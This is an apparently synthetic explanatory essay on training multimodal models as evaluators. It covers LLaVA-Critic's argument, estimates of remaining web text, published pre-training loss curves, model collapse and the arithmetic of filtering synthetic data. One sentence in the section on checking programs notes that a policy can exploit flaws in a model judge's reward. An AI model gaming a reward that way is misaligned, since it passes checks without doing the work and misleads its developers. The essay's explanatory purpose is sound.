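# Training large multimodal models to evaluate, and why it matters as pre-training data runs short

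## Multimodal models, their training stages, and what an evaluator does

A large multimodal model, also called a vision-language model, is a language model that accepts images as well as text, and often video or sound. People use these models to read charts, answer questions about photographs and operate software from screenshots. Developers can also train one to judge how well another model has answered a question about an image. A model in that role is called an evaluator, judge, critic or reward model, and the model it judges is called the generator or, in reinforcement learning, the policy. *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), first released in October 2024, introduced what it describes as the first open-source multimodal model trained as a general evaluator. The paper also argued that this skill was becoming pivotal because of how developers train multimodal models.

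### How an image gets into a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. Images must also be converted into vectors. To handle this, most multimodal models combine a vision encoder, a language model, and a connector between the two, according to *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

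*Vision Inference Former* (2026) describes the steps. The encoder E turns an image I into a sequence of visual vectors, V = E(I). The connector f, often a very small network, converts these into vectors f(V) of the same size as the language model's own. The language model receives f(V) and the vectors of the question's text, T, as a single sequence, Z = [f(V), T]. It writes its answer one token at a time, at each step computing a probability for every possible next token given Z and the answer so far. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, the connector compresses each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

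An evaluator of this design receives the image only as those vectors. If the encoder misses a small object, the language model cannot recover it. Developers also often reuse components. For example, *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* notes that Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-Qwen2-7B have the same language backbone. An evaluator may well therefore share blind spots with the model it judges.

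Designs differ in how early image and text mix. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses "late fusion" for a ready-made encoder attached to a frozen language model, "mid-fusion" for a backbone trained jointly on both kinds of input (where it places Qwen3-VL), and "early fusion" for a single network with no separate encoder. Some recent models also generate images or speech, but an evaluator only has to produce words or a number.

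### Pre-training, post-training and synthetic data

Pre-training comes first and uses most of the data. The model predicts each next token in a very large body of mostly human-made material, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The Qwen Team began with a finished language model and first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar material. It then trained all three parts together on about a trillion tokens, on another trillion with longer inputs, and on 100 billion with inputs of up to 262,144 tokens. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used more data. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the team took a text model pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens and trained it on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images.

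This gives a model broad knowledge of what things look like, what people call them, and how sentences and arguments usually continue. The model does not yet reliably do what a user asks.

Post-training shapes that behaviour with far less data. The Qwen Team used three methods for Qwen3-VL. It fine-tuned the model on about 1.2 million worked examples. It used distillation, in which a weaker model learns to match a stronger one's outputs. It also used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers to a question and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reasoning part of the reinforcement learning used only about 30,000 questions. *Kimi K2.5* illustrates what reinforcement learning is for. After fine-tuning on text examples alone, the model could work with images but sometimes ignored them. The Kimi team then rewarded correct answers on tasks that require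 looking at the image, such as counting objects or reading charts, and scores on visual benchmarks rose.

Synthetic data is training data that a model wrote or altered. Much post-training data is synthetic. For example, the Kimi Team used its own earlier models and in-house specialist models to generate candidate answers for fine-tuning. Pre-training uses synthetic data too, so the division between human data in pre-training and model-written data in post-training is only rough. For Qwen3-VL, a specially tuned older model rewrote the captions of web images, and the team synthesized over 12 million step-by-step solutions to problems that include pictures.

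### Judging a toy train

An evaluator's input always includes the image, the question and one or two answers. Its developers usually add criteria, such as accuracy or clarity, and sometimes a reference answer already known to be good. The output is a score or a preference, often with reasons.

Two answers about a picture of a toy train might give different counts of its cars, six in one and four in the other.

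In a pointwise judgment, the evaluator receives one of these answers by itself and scores it. With a sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the evaluator writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. If the train has four cars, the six-car answer should get a low score and the reasoning should mention the miscount. In a pairwise judgment, the evaluator receives both answers together and picks the better one, which here is the four-car answer. Many pairwise prompts also allow a tie. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the evaluator is told to give the number of the better response or state that the two are equally good.

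Pairwise and pointwise judgments give different information. Suppose the train has five cars. Both answers are then off by one, and a pairwise evaluator can correctly report a tie, but only pointwise scores would show whether both answers are good or both are bad. Comparing is easier for the evaluator, though, because it doesn't need a stable idea of what a 7 means. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes pairwise ranking as central to collecting preferences, and pointwise scoring as the form that matters when the absolute level counts, as in marking a student's work against a rubric.

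An evaluator can also contradict itself between the two methods. It might give the six-car answer a 7 and the four-car answer a 6 when it scores them separately, then prefer the four-car answer when it compares them. *FairJudge* (2026) calls this a common and underexplored failure of model judges, and directly trains a judge to avoid it.

Evaluators also differ in the form of their verdicts. A scalar reward model has a small extra layer that outputs only a number. A generative evaluator writes its verdict in words, usually after some written reasoning, so a person can at least check whether the stated reason fits the picture.

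### Benchmarks, checking programs and people

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and an evaluator can serve as that rule. OmniEval, the system in *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* (2026), includes a small language model that takes a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and returns a reason and a verdict of 0 or 1. Its developers trained this evaluator on the outputs of 16 models across 155 benchmarks. On 1,566 human-verified test cases, its accuracy rose from 56.1% before training to 85.0%, slightly above the 84.3% of the commercial model Claude Haiku 4.5. This is a good result for a model small enough to run without a graphics processor, but the reference answer makes the job much easier. For example, if the reference answer says that a train in a picture has four cars, the evaluator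 only has to compare two pieces of text and doesn't need the picture.

A plain program can often make that comparison without a learned evaluator. Researchers call a reward from such a check a verifiable reward. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact string matching for one group of questions, a tool that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions for another, and test cases for code. For trivia and medical questions, whose correct answers can be worded in many ways, it uses a language model that compares the answer with the reference and replies yes or no.

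Visual tasks have their own checks. *Kimi K2.5* bases the reward for counting on the distance between the model's number and the true one, and the reward for outlining an object on the overlap between the predicted region and the real one. The counting check would work for the toy train if someone had already counted the cars. For open-ended requests, where helpfulness or the look of a finished page matters, the Kimi Team uses generative evaluators. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, fixed rules are precise and leave the model less room to exploit a flaw in the reward, while a model judge is less likely to reject a valid answer for its unusual format or phrasing.

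Human feedback is people's judgment of a model's answers, which can take the form of a choice between two answers, a ranking, a score or a written critique. An and colleagues describe several collections of this feedback for multimodal models. For LLaVA-RLHF, people chose between candidate answers. For RLHF-V, they marked the exact parts of an answer that described things absent from the image, called hallucinations. RLAIF-V then replaced part of the human feedback with feedback from AI. An evaluator is a model that does the judging in place of people. Developers train it on human judgments, or on those of a stronger model, and can then run it as often as they like, but it keeps any mistakes it learned from those judgments.

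### Measuring agreement

To find out how good the stand-in is, researchers usually compare its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same answers.

The usual measure for pairwise judgments is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the evaluator and people agree. Accuracy depends on whether ties are counted. If people call 20 of 100 pairs a tie, and an evaluator that never declares ties agrees with them on 64 of the other 80, its accuracy without ties is 64/80, or 80%, and its accuracy with ties is 64/100, or 64%. Comparing two evaluators therefore means little unless ties are counted the same way for both. Random guessing is also right half the time when there are two possible verdicts, but only a third of the time when there are three.

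A scalar reward model scores each answer separately and prefers the one with the higher score, so the order of the answers cannot affect its verdict. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) counts an exact tie between two scores as half a correct verdict. A generative evaluator that takes both answers in one prompt may change its verdict when their order changes, so some benchmarks present each pair in both orders.

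For pointwise scores there are two common measures. Pearson correlation, written r, captures how closely the evaluator's scores y follow people's scores x along a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Kendall's tau depends only on order. C is the number of pairs of answers that the evaluator and people rank the same way, and D is the number they rank in opposite ways. Without ties, tau = (C − D) / (C + D). Several variants correct for ties.

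Suppose people score four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an evaluator scores the same answers 6, 7, 9 and 8. The evaluator reverses only the order of the last two, so C is 5, D is 1, and tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Pearson's r is 0.8. Neither measure reflects that the evaluator's scores are five points too high on average.

Whether a constant error in the scores matters depends on how they are used. Someone choosing the best of several answers needs only their order. Reinforcement learning often works despite a constant error too. The method in *Kimi K2.5* subtracts the average reward of all the answers to a question from the reward of each, so an extra five points on every answer cancels out. But if a school or a company uses the score itself, with a pass mark of 5, all four answers would pass even though people would have failed them.

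### The argument of 2024

With these terms in place, the case that Xiong and colleagues made for training evaluators comes to four premises:

1. Data from the web, the main material of pre-training, is nearing its limit.
2. Effort therefore moves to post-training on synthetic data.
3. Synthetic data is only as good as the judgment that selects it.
4. Evaluation therefore becomes a capability worth training in its own right.

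Developers might turn to post-training simply because it works, even with plenty of web data left. They would still need some way to tell good synthetic answers from bad ones, so the need for evaluators does not depend entirely on a data shortage.

The step from the third premise to the fourth is easier to dispute. Where a program can check the answer, it can do the selecting. Where it can't, a developer might prompt a strong general model to act as judge instead of training an evaluator. Xiong and colleagues answer this second objection by reporting that LLaVA-Critic's scores are as reliable as those of OpenAI's GPT models, or more so.

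Their case would also be stronger if judging were a separate skill that did not simply improve along with answering. *FairJudge* calls judging "a distinct capability class", on the evidence that training a model to judge did not damage its understanding of images. That shows that a model can have both skills, which is a weaker claim. Wang and colleagues have more direct evidence. Four models with extra training in reasoning about images were, on average, worse judges than the base model they all started from.

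Xiong and colleagues name three uses for a trained evaluator. It can assess answers to complex tasks in place of people, produce the reward signal for reinforcement learning, and guide search at inference time (while a finished model is answering a question), for instance by picking the best of several candidate answers. The first use saves only the work of assessment. If an evaluator marks a thousand descriptions of toy trains, people no longer have to mark them, but some other model still has to write them.

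## Is pre-training data running short?

The first premise, that web data is nearing its limit, partly means that developers have already used most of the human-made material that exists. People who say this usually also mean that extra pre-training now improves models less than it used to. Xiong and colleagues also claim that developers turned to post-training because of the shortage. Some of these claims could be true without the others. For example, developers might learn to get more out of the same text, so that a shortage does little harm.

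### Counting the web

The best-known estimate of supply comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the effective stock of public human-generated text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that a leading model's training set would match that stock in size between 2026 and 2032.

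The full paper, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues first posted in 2022 and later revised, shows where the number comes from. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three inputs are uncertain, especially the page count. When the researchers simulated the range of possible values, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. A separate calculation based on the number of internet users and how much they post gave 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including pages that search engines don't index.

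Two adjustments turn this raw count into an effective stock. The first is to exclude low-quality text, because much of the web is junk and models do better without it. From other groups' filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. The second adjustment increases the stock, because developers can train on the same text more than once, although each further pass teaches the model less. Earlier experiments put the maximum gain from repetition at 3 to 15 times the original data. Villalobos and colleagues capped it at 5 times, because the higher figures would take an impractical number of passes. For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and counting each one three times gives 306 trillion.

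The forecast is very sensitive to these adjustments. In 2022 the same group predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It had counted about 10 trillion tokens of it, assuming that good data meant a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold, and that repeating text in training did little harm, which raised it another two to five times. The predicted date moved from 2024 to 2028, mostly because researchers had changed their minds about which text was usable.

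### How close developers have come

The largest training sets of 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues found that training sets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 each year. At that pace, the largest would reach 58 trillion tokens in 2026 and 330 trillion in 2028, which is roughly how they arrived at their median date.

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 on about 30 trillion tokens in all, which puts it behind that trend. The total is a tenth of the estimated stock, and half of it was a mixture of text and images. Moonshot publishes its token counts, but the leading American companies mostly keep theirs secret. For them, the amount of computation gives an indirect check.

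Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly C = 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP). For a fixed compute budget, a model performs best with about 20 tokens per parameter, which is called the compute-optimal ratio. Developers often overtrain, meaning they train a smaller model on more tokens, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Meta's Llama 3-70B, for example, was trained on about 10 times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter. If k is this overtraining factor, then D = 20kN, and substituting this into the first formula gives D = √(20kC/6). The table applies this formula to three sizes of training run.

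| Training compute | Tokens if compute-optimal | Tokens if overtrained 10 times | Tokens if overtrained 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 18 trillion | 58 trillion | 180 trillion |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 56 trillion | 180 trillion | 560 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 410 trillion | 1,300 trillion | 4,100 trillion |

The bottom row shows the training run that Villalobos and colleagues expected to use up the stock, probably in 2028, even with compute-optimal training. No developer is known to have trained a model with close to that much compute. The middle row shows the highest estimate for any model so far, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The estimate comes from Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database. A run of that size would need the full 300 trillion tokens only if OpenAI had overtrained the model by a factor of about 29.

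The top row is an upper limit for most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of them, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Overtraining by a factor of 29 may be plausible. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained, and Epoch modelled developers' profits and found that overtraining by up to 100 times could make commercial sense. If the true stock is 100 trillion tokens, at the low end of Epoch's interval, a factor of three would be enough to use it up. But the formula assumes that all the computation went into pre-training on human text, and some of it surely went into reinforcement learning, images and model-written text. So OpenAI could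 be close to the limit for its largest models, while Anthropic probably isn't for most of its own.

### Pictures and video

For a multimodal model, the supply of images and video matters too, but estimates of that supply are much cruder than those for text. Villalobos and colleagues put the web's images at the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion, and gave no uncertainty interval for either figure. They counted each image, and each second of video, as about 30 tokens, so the totals correspond to about 10 trillion images and 1.4 million years of video.

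Together, these are more than three times the raw estimate for the indexed text web. But the comparison depends heavily on the rate used to convert them into tokens. A vision encoder that used 300 tokens per image would make the estimated stock of images ten times as large without adding any information. Neither figure is adjusted for quality or duplicates, so neither is comparable to the 300 trillion tokens of *effective* text.

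To learn what things in pictures are called, a model also needs relevant descriptions of them, and many images on the web have a poor caption or none, so not every image supplies a useful image-text pair. The Qwen Team had a model rewrite the captions of web images for Qwen3-VL, which suggests that the text was the weak part. Multimodal developers may therefore be short of good writing about pictures, which more crawling would not supply.

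Villalobos and colleagues expected text to run short before other media, partly because images and video are easier to generate. The ways they listed around a text shortage include learning from other media, using synthetic data, and using data more efficiently. Their estimates do not support the claim that visual data is nearly used up.

### The loss records

If a shortage were already hurting pre-training, it should show up in how well new models predict text. The usual measure is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next one. The tester repeats this for every token in a test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

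L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and a lower loss is better. A loss of 0.99 means the model gives the correct next token an average probability of about 37% (a geometric mean), and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

Companies had kept their models' loss values secret. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed loss as a common measure for deciding when developers should slow down. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest released model, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732, according to 机器之心.

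The loss fell much faster after February 2026. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The later rate is seven times the earlier one, though METR's range for the speed-up is about 4 to 10 times. At the earlier rate, getting from GPT-4's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have taken almost seven years.

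Xiong and colleagues were writing in the middle of the earlier, slow period for pre-training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 was almost entirely in post-training, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. An outsider who guessed in October 2024 that pre-training had matured would have described OpenAI's models fairly well. Raschka thinks pre-training never plateaued and was merely boring, while reinforcement learning got most of the attention. The evidence supports Mowshowitz's view better for those years and Raschka's better for the period since.

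Anthropic responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which its chief science officer published losses going back to the first Claude model. They show a milder version of the same pattern. The loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in June 2024, then stayed there through three successive Sonnet models, up to February 2025. By April 2026 it was 0.250, and by November it was 0.237 for the released Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an internal model.

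How much Anthropic sped up during 2026 depends on whether the internal models count. From April to November, the released models improved at a rate of about 0.022 a year, much like before. If the internal model is the endpoint, the rate is about 0.043. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) relays Kaplan's caution that the heights of the two companies' curves can't be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. But neither curve flattens in 2026, as it would if developers had reached a limit.

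### What the loss cannot settle

OpenAI's test data is a small set of the company's own code, so it contains no images and little ordinary prose. Adding more code to the training mix will probably improve the score on it, whatever happens to the supply of web text. Raschka mentions the proportion of code as an example of the unglamorous adjustments that still bring gains. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

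A tokenizer change around 2024 would not explain a bend in 2026, though, so something probably did change at OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years and then solved its problems. In about March 2026, the research that had piled up went into a single model, which OpenAI president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition. OpenAI also had much more computing power by then than its last successful scale-up had used, so it could make several quick jumps in size. On this account, the curve is steep because OpenAI is clearing a backlog, and the slope should ease once the backlog is gone. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the explanation that any other would have to improve on.

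The other, more dramatic explanation is that AI systems now speed up the research that produces their successors. If so, the steep slope could continue.

It is also unclear why progress on broader measures of capability has not sped up as much as progress on OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested in a December 5 note that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. Such differences would affect capability test results but not loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less than its usual reports.

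The dispute matters less to the question of data than it might seem, because pre-training can improve without new human text, through a backlog of research, more computing power and AI-assisted research. gw's explanation for the slow years, that OpenAI had trouble making larger runs work, doesn't involve a data shortage either. The records do leave open the possibility that developers may have run low on human text and made up the difference with synthetic text. In that case, the claim about returns would still be wrong even though the claim about supply was right.

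### Getting more from the same text

Patel and Han tried to measure how much of past progress came from data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly known recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of training text. They then trained small models using combinations of recipe and data, such as a recent recipe with old data, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

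Better data reduced the computation needed much more than better recipes did. With the 2025 data, a model needed about a twelfth of the computation to reach the same score as with the 2019 data. Better recipes reduced the computation by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection had only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the later ones drew on the whole web and used trained classifiers to pick out useful pages.

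This shows that developers can gain a lot by choosing text better, but it also means that a real shortage would hit the main source of past progress. Patel and Han note that a developer can scrape the whole web only once, and that filtering the same pages again can bring only limited gains. They did not test synthetic data, and they leave open whether it gets developers past that limit. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a hundred-millionth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. They suspect that filtering helps big models less, because big models have room for mediocre text and because strict filtering leaves so little text that developers have to repeat it dozens of times.

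Moderate repetition works better. In experiments that Villalobos and colleagues cite, repeating text and adding code each made up for the loss of as much as 75% of the text budget. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), by Kim, Kotha and colleagues, examines how a developer should use a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. Adding passes over the text and parameters eventually makes the model overfit, meaning it memorizes its training text and predicts new text worse. The researchers fixed this by penalizing large parameter values about 30 times as strongly as usual. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that, with unlimited computing power, combining the two methods would match their baseline with about a fifth of the data. Their main experiments used only 200 million tokens, so the gain at the scale of a commercial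 model is an extrapolation.

Another option is to have a model rephrase documents, so that training on the same content again is not an exact repeat. The Qwen Team's rewritten captions apply this idea to visual data. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues judged that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and code.

If none of this works, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that a developer could still train a larger model on the same text, with gains equivalent to about 100 times more compute before they level off. Even a true shortage would therefore slow pre-training gradually.

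### Why developers turned to post-training

The claim about motive is the hardest to test, because developers rarely explain how they divide their budgets. But there is good evidence that post-training was worth the money whether or not data was running short. Kaplan compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The figures below are as reported by 机器之心.

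| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The capability score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI put more into pre-training GPT-4.5 and got a clearly better loss, but the model scored 12 points below o3. A company that saw these results would move effort into post-training even if it had unlimited new text.

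The timing of recent progress supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *have ai capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up in the same few months that developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason at length before answering. One index showed no acceleration, but it came from a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, and suggests that each jump came when that company scaled up reinforcement learning. A shortage of web text does not explain this gap of about a year very well, because both companies draw on the same public web and would have been affected at roughly the same time.

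Few figures are available on how companies actually divide computing power between pre-training and post-training. An outside commenter in the forum discussion *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pre-training in scale for xAI's Grok 4, and possibly for GPT-5. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't explain why companies used that much computing power for post-training.

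The move away from pre-training was also temporary. The steep fall in loss during 2026 means that OpenAI went back to improving pre-training as soon as it could, and Pachocki's proposal for common limits on loss would have little point if a lack of data already limited it. Kaplan objects that such limits would push companies towards still more reinforcement learning. If companies adopted them, they would have a policy reason to favour post-training.

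The evidence therefore supports only a weaker version of Xiong and colleagues' premise. The supply of human text is finite, and training a few heavily overtrained models may already take most of it, but there is no comparable evidence for images or video. Pre-training at OpenAI nearly stalled around the time Xiong and colleagues wrote, but it has since recovered. The best-supported reason for the growth of post-training is that it made models much more capable. That is still enough to support the paper's argument about evaluators.

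## Why synthetic data needs an evaluator

Post-training uses a great deal of model-written data. Xiong and colleagues' third premise is that this data is only as good as the judgment used to select it. One way to test this premise is to have a model write training data, train a new model on all of it without any selection, and repeat the cycle with the new model.

### Training on unfiltered output

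When each generation of models learns from the output of the one before, the errors compound. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called the result model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare cases start to disappear in early collapse, and by late collapse the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

The main cause is sampling, which *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and then makes a new die that matches those ten rolls. The new die can never land on 2. An outcome with probability q is missing from a sample of size M with probability (1 − q)^M, which for a given face is (5/6)^10, or about 16%. The chance that at least one of the six faces is missing is about 73%. Without new data a lost outcome can't return, so repeated sampling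 eventually leaves only one outcome. Further error can arise if the model is too limited to represent the data or if the training procedure doesn't find the best parameters.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a standard collection of real text. They had it write a continuation for every block of that text, fine-tuned the next generation on the continuations, and repeated the process. With no real text kept, perplexity on real text (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) rose from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation, the damage was minor, although those models also trained for twice as many passes over the data.

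### Replacing real data or adding to it

In most early experiments, researchers threw away the old data in each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that data on the web accumulates instead, and they compared the two cases. They pre-trained series of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, starting from a set of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new set of the same size to train the next. The loss on test stories rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but it stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

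The larger training set does not explain the difference, because models trained on a purely synthetic set that grew at the same pace still got worse, though more slowly. The fixed original set protected the models even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written its stories.

Accumulating data gave less protection to a model that generated faces. Its error still rose slowly, and the faces lost details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the error of linear models stays below a fixed limit if data accumulates, while earlier work had shown that it grows in proportion to the number of rounds if data is replaced.

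Other theoretical results are less reassuring. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much synthetic data can be used before mixing in real data no longer prevents collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress. This conflicts less with the work of Gerstgrasser and colleagues than it seems to. They ask whether error keeps growing over many generations, while the 0.1% result is about whether a model keeps improving as its training set grows. A model's error can stop growing over generations even if adding more data no longer improves the model.

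Synthetic data does not always need an evaluator to avoid harming a model, because keeping the original data can prevent collapse without one. But developers usually generate data to make a model better.

### Collapse in models that handle images

In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) ran the cycle for ten generations on BLIP-2, which captions images, and Stable Diffusion, which makes images from captions. They used 1,000 examples from a standard set of captioned photographs.

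As BLIP-2 collapsed, its captions unusually became more varied and used a larger vocabulary, but they also became less grammatical and less like human captions. Stable Diffusion lost variety as expected, and background details vanished from its images. Yet the images matched their captions better on an automatic measure, because the captions didn't mention the missing details. An evaluator that used only this measure would have scored the collapse as an improvement.

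Hu and colleagues also used the two models together. In one version, a frozen copy of one model relabelled the other's output in each round, for example by writing new captions for the generated images. In the other, both models kept training on the shared synthetic data.

| Training setup | Image error after 10 generations (lower is better) | Caption similarity to human captions (higher is better) |
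|---|---|---|
| Each model alone | 253.2 | 0.017 |
| A frozen partner relabels | 223.1 | 0.032 |
| Both models keep training | 312.5 | 0.009 |

The gain in caption similarity from relabelling is within the margin of error, but the gain for images is clearer. The frozen model had learned from human data, so it kept adding information from outside the cycle. Two models that learned only from each other got worse faster than either did alone.

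### The arithmetic of filtering

A frozen model that relabels data writes something new. An evaluator only accepts or rejects, and simple arithmetic shows how much this can achieve.

Suppose a generator answers N questions and a share p of its answers is correct. The evaluator accepts correct answers at rate a and wrong answers at rate b. It then accepts paN correct answers and (1 − p)bN wrong ones, so:

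share of answers kept = pa + (1 − p)b

share of kept answers that are correct = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose there are 1,000 answers, with p = 0.3, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. The evaluator accepts 240 of the 300 correct answers and 140 of the 700 wrong ones. It therefore keeps 380 answers, or 38%, and 63% of those are correct. That is more than double the original 30%, even though the evaluator misjudges one answer in five.

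If a = b, the second formula reduces to p. The evaluator then throws away answers at random, and nothing is gained, whether it accepts 90% of everything or 10%. What matters is the ratio of a to b, which is easiest to see with odds:

odds of a correct answer after filtering = odds before filtering × a/b

In the example, odds of 3 to 7 become 12 to 7. If only 5% of the generator's answers were correct, the same evaluator would produce a set that was 17% correct. The quality of synthetic data therefore depends on both the generator and the evaluator, which is a weaker claim than Xiong and colleagues' premise. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) uses the same formula for a classifier that tries to separate real data from model-written data.

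The formula also shows how selection can add information without adding text. The generator's output does not reveal which of its answers are right. In the example, each verdict provides about 0.24 bits of information about whether an answer is right, compared with about 0.88 bits for a perfect yes-or-no verdict. A verdict with a = b provides none. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) finds this pattern in earlier experiments, where training on a model's own output tended to fail without a lasting outside signal but succeeded with a strict checker or a stable reference.

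In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found that a small model could produce many more good answers than it could pick out, leaving many for an evaluator to find. They trained the model to calculate eigenvalues, which are characteristic numbers of a matrix. Its usual answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate to which it gave the highest probability was that close for only 19.2%.

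### How good the evaluator has to be

Feng and colleagues also proved a limit on the errors that training can tolerate. Their simplest case has two possible labels, unlimited synthetic data, and a new model that trains only on accepted examples. In this section's symbols, the new model becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate, 1 − p, is below a/(a + b), and gets every label wrong if the rate is above it.

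This condition simplifies to pa > (1 − p)b, which means that more than half of the accepted labels must be correct. With unlimited data, the correct majority outweighs the errors. An evaluator with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 can therefore make useful training data from the output of a generator that is right only 21% of the time. Real tasks are harder because data is limited and wrong answers often share the same mistake.

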